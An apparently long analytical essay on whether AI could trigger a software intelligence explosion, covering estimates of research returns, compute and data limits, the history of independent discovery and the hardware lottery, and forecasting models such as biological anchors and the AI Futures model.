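*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates g_R by averaging the growth of each research input, weighted by its share of spending. It cites estimates that staff at leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year, that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff grew 2.5-fold and experiments made up the other two-thirds of spending, research effort grew about threefold a year. Calculated from the logarithms of these growth factors, r is then 1.0 if software improves 3-fold a year and 2.1 if it improves 10-fold.

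This is only a rough illustration. Companies also use compute to run AI models that help with research, and there is no public data on how much. The software rates describe the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run it.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that earlier estimates of r fell on both sides of 1 but relied on a software gain of 3-fold a year. His own guess of 10-fold would make an explosion look much more likely. But he thinks the estimates also err in the other direction, because they attribute gains from growing training budgets to research effort.

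Scale-dependent improvements cause this flaw because they raise g_A as compute grows, even without new discoveries. If compute stopped growing, this part of the gain would disappear.

The effect could be large. According to the Forethought figures given earlier, fixing training compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have reduced the gain over LSTMs between 2017 and 2025 from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. That would halve both the gain on a logarithmic scale and any r estimated from those years, roughly cancelling the increase from using Ho's 10-fold rate.

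Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. Automated researchers might find many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that help enormously at current budgets. He suspects such ideas are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Better data might be an exception, because it may depend less on training compute. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated research makes software 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

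### Davidson's correction

Tom Davidson replied to this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). He agrees that scale-dependent gains inflate r but thinks the effect is probably small, which he illustrates with invented numbers.

A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a new model with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a compute efficiency gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

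To find the gain at fixed compute, the company should instead use the 2026 methods to train a model with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. This model would be weaker, and the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, r would fall by 24%.

This is much less than half because the comparison starts from the 2025 methods instead of the LSTM. Those methods already include the transformer, so its growing advantage cancels out. Only the methods added in 2026 can inflate the gain, and only over a threefold increase in compute.

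Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which would reduce the bias further. If new methods arrived steadily through the year in his example, quarterly measurements would cut the bias to about a quarter of its original size, and correcting for it would lower r by only about 7%.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion that the effect is small depends on a guess about how companies measure progress and on numbers that Davidson made up. Most public estimates don't use this method. Ho and colleagues fitted a single trend to a decade of models, so their estimate could contain the larger bias. Even a modest correction matters if r is close to 1. Lowering r by 24% would still allow an explosion if r started at 1.5, since it would fall to 1.14, but not if it started at 1.2 and fell to 0.91.

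Testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget also isn't quite the same as a year without extra compute. Researchers chose those methods for the larger budget, and might have found others that worked better at the smaller one. On the other hand, they had more compute for finding good methods.

A company could largely determine how big the correction is by training models with its old and new methods at the same few compute budgets. Davidson asks companies to publish this kind of data.

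### Compute for experiments

AIs doing research would need compute to test their ideas, just as human researchers do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of AI labour would grow rapidly while research compute stayed fixed. Forethought includes this limit in its simulations of an explosion by treating experiment compute as a constant input alongside labour.

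Whether the limit is serious depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour and E compute for experiments, with equal weights:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much research effort increases if L and E both start at 1 and only L grows. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E.

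| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, so a lack of experiments eventually stops the acceleration however high r is. When σ is 1, effort grows only with the square root of labour, so an explosion requires an r above 2. When σ is above 1, a lack of experiments slows progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating.

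In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on leading AI companies. Labour and compute were good substitutes in their first specification, but in their second, which measured experiment compute relative to the size of the best models, each was of little use without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

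The two specifications rest on different assumptions about which experiments matter. As software improves, reproducing last year's best model takes less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments of that kind. But a test at the full size of today's best models still takes as much compute as before. If smaller tests are good enough, better software partly makes up for the lack of additional compute.

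Evidence from past innovations doesn't settle the question either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each of 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But among innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year.

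But a count of innovations gives a minor change the same weight as a major one, and Josephson reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's result therefore suggests that limited hardware would still allow many innovations, though perhaps not the most valuable ones.

### Data

Davidson has also examined whether data shortages could stop an explosion. In a September 2026 article for Forethought, he concludes that they would slow it down but not prevent acceleration.

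He isn't worried about the amount of data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. He is more concerned about data quality, which becomes harder to improve once it passes the best human work, and about what he calls the "paradigm tax".

AI systems that do AI research might struggle to use their own inventions. This problem would appear around the time a company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The systems would know today's methods extremely well, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them, but they would probably still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. If they invented a successor to the transformer, no such examples would exist, and the systems might fall below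 human level at using it until they had generated enough to learn from.

Davidson argues that data problems wouldn't stop acceleration, because each new paradigm would face roughly the same handicap as the one before. If every step took 50% longer than expected, later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. In the growth model, the handicap lowers δ but leaves r unchanged. He would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

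That depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, and there is little evidence either way. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If data problems lengthened each doubling by 12% more than the one before, they would cancel the acceleration. Davidson points out that data has already been approaching the quality of the best human work in many areas, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

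He takes training compute more seriously than data. He accepts that if holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would also halve, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The growth model assumes that AI can do all of the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the second assumption implausible because it implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

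Tadepalli instead separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold back the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more and more tasks.

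Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, research output can't exceed the output of the human researchers alone multiplied by:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how easily one research task can replace another, to 0.61. At that value, research output is limited to about 6 times human output when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Most of the potential speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

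Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each requirement, and both values must be above 1. He estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons and takes efficiency growth from published studies.

| Requirement | Central estimate of r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The pace of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion followed in 85% of the cases in the fastest fifth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

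The 49% figure is probably too high for a world with fixed hardware. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The published efficiency rates probably also include gains from growing budgets. Lowering the efficiency estimate of 1.07 by 24%, as in Davidson's example, gives 0.81, and even the 7% correction takes it just below 1. But these corrections are small compared with the width of the interval.

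Some evidence also suggests that large numbers of AI researchers may not make up for their weaknesses. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may level off. In the growth model, this means a lower λ, so estimates of r based on human research would be too high for AI research. If λ were half as large for copies of an AI as for human researchers, r would also be half as large.

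Ord calls the standard result a "labour explosion" because it increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. He thinks this result may underestimate what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. His argument is reasonable if AI can already do every research task. Until then, Tadepalli's limit applies, and more labour alone isn't enough.

### How quickly the loop can turn

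When r is 1.5, the growth model predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time. If the first doubling takes three months, all the rest happen within about a year after it. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen, and gives a physical reason why it couldn't.

Before a better AI system can speed up research, someone has to build it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one full round the "generation time". In the example above, the 16th doubling would take less than three days. If each round required a training run of several weeks, the doublings couldn't keep getting shorter. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

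Progress could still accelerate. In one of Ord's examples, A grows at a rate of A × log(A). Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at all times. An r above 1 is therefore a reason to expect acceleration, but not superintelligence within days.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses the same delay to derive a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If this number is 1.5, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 1.5 times per development cycle, or 2.25 times a year with six-month cycles, no matter how productive the researchers are. Companies can go faster only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback. The number can fall below 1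 as a research paradigm runs out of improvements, which would end the acceleration until someone found a new paradigm.

### How strong the feedback is now

Because people still do much of the research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a condition that doesn't assume full automation. It multiplies three quantities:

1. The percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in AI capability.
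2. The return to that effort in software efficiency, which is r.
3. The percentage increase in capability from a 1% increase in software efficiency.

If the product is above 1, each gain in capability leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without more compute or people.

The paper calculates that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback between AI capability and AI research to sustain itself. It roughly estimates that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. The leading ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so research productivity would have to grow about 7-fold a year, but at 9% per point it grows about 3.3-fold. On these figures, the feedback isn't strong enough, though the paper finds signs that it has been getting stronger.

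The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which are weak evidence. METR gave little weight to similar reports at Anthropic. If the reported speedups are too high, the feedback is weaker than 9% suggests.

Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* but thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The paper's own figures imply that about 1.7 times would be enough. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show a weak feedback loop, and that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace of progress, because each advance takes more resources than the last. But he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

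According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

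Anthropic compiled this index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them, so outsiders can't easily check it. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly that work improves AI. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 26% of research tasks and people did the rest alone, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about 2.2-fold. The comparison is loose because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but it shows how the index could rise quickly while overall progress sped up much less.

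Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two. Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that the feedback could sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a company can progress quickly because it has more staff and compute, and that feedback that has just become self-sustaining may at first look like an ordinary speed-up.

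The speed-up may also be temporary if AI helps with only part of the research. For example, if two processes each use half of the training compute and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process needs almost no compute. Some parts have similar limits of their own. If software uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed, for instance, improving it can at most double the speed.

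In practice, compute is unlikely to stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends its condition to include companies that earn more from better AI and spend the money on more chips, which they use to build still better AI. Progress could therefore accelerate even if software feedback is too weak to sustain itself. This loop would probably be slower than software feedback alone, because companies have to earn the revenue and build data centres before each new round.

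## Would the key breakthroughs have come anyway?

Someone else would probably have found most of the ideas behind modern AI within a few years. It is less certain that the ideas would have taken the same form, come in the same order, or arrived when people could use them.

A breakthrough is historically contingent to the extent that it depended on particular people or accidents. The usual test is to imagine that the people who had the idea never worked on it, and then ask how much later it would have arrived and what it would have looked like. This involves four separate questions:

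- **Timing:** how long would the delay have been?
- **Order:** would other ideas have come first, and would they have changed what people looked for next?
- **Form:** would the replacement have been the same idea, or a different solution to the same problem?
- **Who gets there first:** would a different person, company or country have had the early advantage?

An inventor can affect who owns an invention without affecting when it arrives. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone at nearly the same time. Without Bell, the telephone would have arrived at about the same time, but someone else would have owned the patent.

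### The case for inevitability

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know this in advance. *Progression of the Inevitable* gives the examples of two scientists who independently predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846, and of different chemists who found ways to liquefy oxygen within about a month of each other.

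Ogburn thought inventions were mostly new combinations of older ones. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he assumed that human ability stays nearly constant, so the stock of earlier inventions matters more than any inventor's talent. On this view, the transformer became likely once researchers had its components and computers powerful enough to train it.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in the early 1960s, arguing that independent discovery by several people is the norm and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. According to the London Review of Books, he reasoned that scientists worry a lot about being first, which suggests they know others are close behind, and that a discovery can therefore appear to have only one discoverer because the others stopped when they heard the news.

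Merton still thought genius mattered. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he describes a genius as someone whose discoveries a large group of less talented scientists would eventually have made. Losing that person would delay progress but not permanently stop it.

Kelly (2010) extends the argument to the order of inventions. He reasons that if technology converges as biological evolution does, replaying history should produce the same inventions in a very similar order. Simultaneous discoveries are weak evidence for this, because two people inventing the same thing in the same year suggests that it was due by then, but not that it had to come before some other invention.

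### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

In 2024, the researcher John Wentworth asked users of the forum LessWrong for opposite cases, in which a discovery would otherwise have come much later. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, he suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematical theory of communication. The closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and lacked the core ideas. He also suggested penicillin, because people noticed that mould kills bacteria about 30 years before anyone investigated it as a medicine.

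Another of his candidates, special relativity, didn't hold up well. A commenter quoted Einstein's judgement that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". General relativity may be a better example, since the only people who came close were following Einstein's work on it.

Other suggestions in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* are ideas that took decades to catch on. Barbara McClintock reported in the 1940s that some genes move around within chromosomes, but most geneticists didn't accept this until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift about four decades before geologists accepted plate tectonics. These cases are evidence that a correct idea can have little effect for a long time, but not necessarily that nobody else would have had it.

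People cite natural selection on both sides of the debate. Alfred Wallace developed a version of it independently of Charles Darwin, so it is a standard example of simultaneous discovery. But one commenter cites the historian Peter Bowler, who argued in *Darwin Deleted* that without Darwin, biologists would have developed other theories of evolution further and come to natural selection rather late. Both views can be right, because Wallace had the idea but might not have persuaded other biologists as Darwin did.

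### How the examples were chosen

We can't use either kind of list to measure how common independent discovery is. People who compile lists of simultaneous discoveries don't count the ideas that only one person had, so their lists make independent discovery look too common. Lists of unique discoveries make it look too rare, because potential rivals stop looking once someone publishes an idea, and nobody finds out when they would have succeeded.

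A commenter on Wentworth's question noted that it is hard to verify that a discovery was unique unless people ignored it for a long time. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance for decades, but several scientists then rediscovered them, so Mendel may have made little difference to when the field adopted them.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* instead looks at studies that cover whole populations of ideas. In structural biology, researchers deposit protein structures in a confidential database before publication, so duplicated work is visible even if one team publishes first. Independent teams worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, roughly 2.5% per project. For patents, the rate of simultaneous invention was only about 0.02%.

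Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to make the discovery. If the chance of this is p each year, the chance that nobody else makes it in 20 years is (1 − p)^20.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

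These figures assume that the chance stays the same every year. It could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

The chance also depends on how important people expect the discovery to be. The most popular group of proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore thinks important ideas are fairly safe from the loss of any one discoverer if people can see their importance beforehand, but more vulnerable if their importance only becomes clear later.

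Green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make other proteins visible, is a good example from the LessWrong discussion. Somebody discovered it out of curiosity about how jellyfish glow, a subject few researchers studied. Several laboratories later tried it at the same time, when they needed a visible marker.

The same distinction applies to AI. Few people may pursue an improvement that only helps at large scale, so its discovery could be much less inevitable than its eventual importance suggests.

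Any one small improvement might not have been found either, but their total is fairly predictable. If 100 possible improvements each have an independent 50% chance of being found in some period, researchers will usually find between 40 and 60 of them, whereas a single breakthrough with the same odds is as likely to be missed as found.

### Neural networks before cheap graphics chips

The history of neural networks fits well with the view that the key ideas, at least, would have come anyway. Several researchers independently invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change during training. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, appeared by 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation in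 1989. Most researchers didn't consider deep neural networks promising until more than two decades later.

Hooker blames this delay mostly on hardware. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of the simple operations involved at the same time. But ordinary processors worked through instructions in sequence and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Engineers built some specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many were better suited to logic programs than to neural networks. The others were too expensive to keep developing without a large market.

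Video games created that market by accident. Players bought graphics processors (GPUs), which were also good at this kind of arithmetic, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. AlexNet's success in 2012 made the results hard to ignore. Hooker shows how large the difference was by comparing two projects. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

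Without GPUs, the delay to deep learning would have depended on the researchers' budget. Google could already do the work on ordinary processors. A university team with 16 cores would have had to wait about 20 years for cores 1,000 times as fast, assuming speed doubles every two years. Deep learning would probably still have arrived, but large companies might have led it from the start.

Merton's account helps explain why the earlier inventions had so little effect. He pointed out that everyone can ignore a published discovery, so it sometimes has to be made again before it becomes part of a science. For backpropagation, even repeated discovery wasn't enough without suitable hardware.

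### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For example, until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were convenient for systems based on logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

A method's success then affects which chips companies build. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays off only if customers use it for more than three years. Chip companies therefore design for methods that already have many users. Those methods become cheaper, more people adopt them, and the next chips suit them even better. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a similar point about language research, and recommends that researchers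 write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware becomes widely available.

Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as the standard one but runs at a fifth of the speed on current chips. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2 by the usual definition, but it takes 2.5 times as long to train on the same chips, so a company would probably reject it. If the next generation of chips doubles the speed of the standard design only, the new one will take five times as long as the standard one, even though the design itself hasn't changed.

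Hardware may have held back capsule networks, which researchers proposed in 2017 to help image recognition systems cope better with rotated objects and the arrangement of an object's parts. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which engineers had optimised for multiplying tables of numbers. Similarly, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model writes by repeatedly refining a whole passage.

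Hooker admits that such claims are hard to test, because nobody can see how an idea would have done on hardware that doesn't exist. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Companies also adapt chips to new methods when the benefit is clear enough. She gives the example of designs that skip calculations involving zeros, something earlier chips did poorly.

The hardware lottery mainly affects the form that capable AI takes. Many different designs might have led to it, but once one has chips, software and trained engineers, a rival has to be much better to replace it. This also complicates Sutton's preference for methods that can use more compute, because how well a method uses compute depends partly on which chips people have built.

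### The transformer

Attention, the main component of the transformer, was several years old when Google researchers published the design in June 2017. It lets a network draw on the most relevant parts of a text, and had been added to recurrent networks such as the LSTM for machine translation in 2014. The Google team removed the recurrent part and relied on attention instead. In a note to their paper, they credit Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing this and starting work to test it, while colleagues contributed other central parts of the design.

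Others were working on the problem that the transformer addressed. Recurrent networks read text in order, so they can't make full use of a chip that does thousands of operations at once. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that used attention and replaced recurrence with convolutions.

Without the Google team, someone else would therefore probably have found a good alternative to recurrence at about the same time, but it might not have been the transformer. The Facebook system shows that the speed problem had more than one solution, and researchers in 2017 were trying to improve translation, not to find the design that would work best with millions of times more compute. If they had settled on convolutions first, they might have taken years to notice that attention alone scaled better, or they might have found an even better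 design.

The hardware lottery can't fully explain the transformer's success. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap between the transformer and the LSTM in operations rather than training time, so the LSTM's poor fit with GPUs doesn't account for it. However, the transformer's speed on existing chips probably did help it spread and attract years of refinement that the LSTM never received.

No other architecture has clearly replaced the transformer in nine years. This could mean that the transformer was an unusually lucky find, or that chips and software now suit it so well that equally good ideas look worse than they are.

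### Reasoning models

Competitors released reasoning models within a few months of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. These short gaps suggest that OpenAI's early lead had little effect on when the industry as a whole got reasoning models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's competitors would have found the method behind o1 on their own. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users but disclosed the basic method, so competitors knew that the approach worked and was worth a large investment. Outsiders don't know how much each company had already done by then, or how much it learned from OpenAI's results.

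The gaps also understate OpenAI's lead in one respect, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before releasing a model. That period matters most for self-improvement, since a company could use a new method in its own research without releasing anything.

Even so, reasoning models seem more likely to have come anyway than the transformer. Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning were already established, and combining them was obvious enough for many teams to try, though making it work was difficult.

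### How many rivals could find the decisive idea?

Adding researchers and compute makes near-simultaneous discovery more likely. Merton warned that discovery may be "anything but inevitable" if too few people work on a problem. Accounts of simultaneous discovery usually omit how many people tried and failed, so we can't tell from them how many attempts a discovery takes.

A simple calculation shows how much this number matters. Suppose one company finds the idea that sets off rapid self-improvement and keeps it secret, and each rival team working on the problem has an independent 5% chance of finding it each year.

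| Rival teams | Chance that at least one finds it within a year | Median time until one does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 3.4 years |
| 9 | 37% | 18 months |
| 49 | 92% | 3.3 months |

Judging by the number of AI researchers, the real number probably belongs near the bottom of the table, but three factors could put it closer to the first row.

Whether a breakthrough would have come anyway depends partly on how much it costs to test. Thousands of people might think of an idea, but if it only works at large scale, few companies can afford to test it. If the decisive idea is cheap to test, as Byrnes expects, far more groups could find it.

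Commitment to one approach could matter as much. If 45 of the 49 rivals only look for ways to improve transformers and the decisive idea is a different architecture, only the other four might find it. The hardware lottery makes such commitment reasonable for each company, because a company that departs from the standard design gives up the chips and software built for it.

Secrecy also makes rediscovery less likely, because researchers who can't read each other's work start to study different topics. Clancy describes how the First World War split scientists into two camps. The share of citations that went to the other camp's papers fell by 85%, and the two camps' topics grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, an American mathematician was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. AI companies are less isolated,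 since they hire each other's staff and can study each other's products, but they publish less than they used to.

Secrecy can preserve a lead for a long time even after everyone knows what is possible. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms, kept his lens-making methods secret. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, equally powerful microscopes didn't become generally available until many years later.

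AI systems that do research could make it either more or less likely that a breakthrough would have come anyway. A million copies of one model probably wouldn't count as a million independent teams, because they would tend to have similar ideas and overlook the same things. But if rival companies train similar models on much of the same scientific literature, those models might reach the same idea at nearly the same time.

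If two groups made the same breakthrough a few months apart, the earlier group could still be well ahead when the other began. In the earlier example of a group with a k of 1.1 and weekly rounds of improvement, a 3.3-month head start allows about 14 rounds. By then, each round would produce nearly four times as many improvements as at the start, while the second group would just be starting its first round.

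## How can the three be combined in a forecast, and could the decisive step be seen coming?

Forecasters usually combine compute, small improvements and breakthroughs by converting each into effective compute and adding the orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This has worked fairly well for steady progress but is much less reliable for breakthroughs, because forecasters have to guess how often they happen. The method also gives little warning of accelerating self-improvement, because nobody can yet measure precisely how close AI is to it.

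### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods.
2. Reduce this amount each year as software improves.
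3. Project how much compute the largest training run could use each year, given chip prices and developers' willingness to spend.
4. Find the year in which the projected compute reaches the required amount.

The anchors are guesses for the first step, based on comparisons with biology. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* explains that one group, the "neural net anchors", accounts for most of the result. These are estimates of how much training a model would need if it did about as much computation as a human brain. Another anchor uses all the computation that animals' brains have done during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors.

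She treated small improvements and breakthroughs separately. Small improvements steadily lowered the compute requirement, while a breakthrough might make an impossibly large training run feasible. She based the steady trend mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on the other main parts.

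It turned out to be the weakest part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI indicated 10.7-fold growth. Most of the gap came from software, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated a threefold annual improvement. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the increase her forecast required, if the growth rate stayed constant.

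| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only software corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the first row suggests, with a median in the early 2050s. But the comparison shows why one badly estimated trend could shift the forecast so far. The threefold figure is very uncertain, so the corrected forecast could also be wrong by years.

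Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 60% by 2050. One of her main reasons was that AI might only need to automate AI research, which could then speed up everything else. She also thought AI could learn to write code from short tasks, which would take much less compute than learning from tasks that last for months. By March 2026, she had concluded that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

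### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Cotra's original model, software improved at a fixed rate however capable AI became. Tom Davidson's 2023 model removed this assumption. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks. Research then speeds up, which makes effective compute grow faster.

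Astral Codex Ten reports that this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, although the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Davidson's date as 2040. When John Crox later replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's, the model gave 2030. On Astral Codex Ten's figures, the feedback brought the date forward by 10 years, and correcting the ordinary growth rates brought it forward by another 13. The growth rates may therefore be a larger source of forecasting error than the feedback loop.

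### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used a trend in what AI can do instead of a comparison with the brain. Its 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizons for coding to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. AI must then also acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, before it can automate all of AI research.

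The model includes compute growth, but in most simulations more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software. Automated coding eventually stops helping much because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Whether progress then accelerates without more compute depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In the median case, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes less than 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years in the median case, but less than ten months if each took 70% as long as the one before. In the full model, growing compute makes takeoff faster than research taste alone would.

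The AI Futures Project also compared the model with its predecessor and found that the new one predicts full coding automation three to five years later. The new model gives partly automated research a smaller effect, partly because the old one neglected diminishing returns, and this accounts for about two years of the difference. Three other changes each added about a year: expecting slower growth in compute and staff, including compute for experiments, and updating the estimates of other inputs.

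These changes to the model shifted the forecast more than the new evidence did. Three months later, new evidence moved the forecast earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after adding results for newer models, among other changes.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies less on time horizons, since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. It also extrapolates revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

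time left = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

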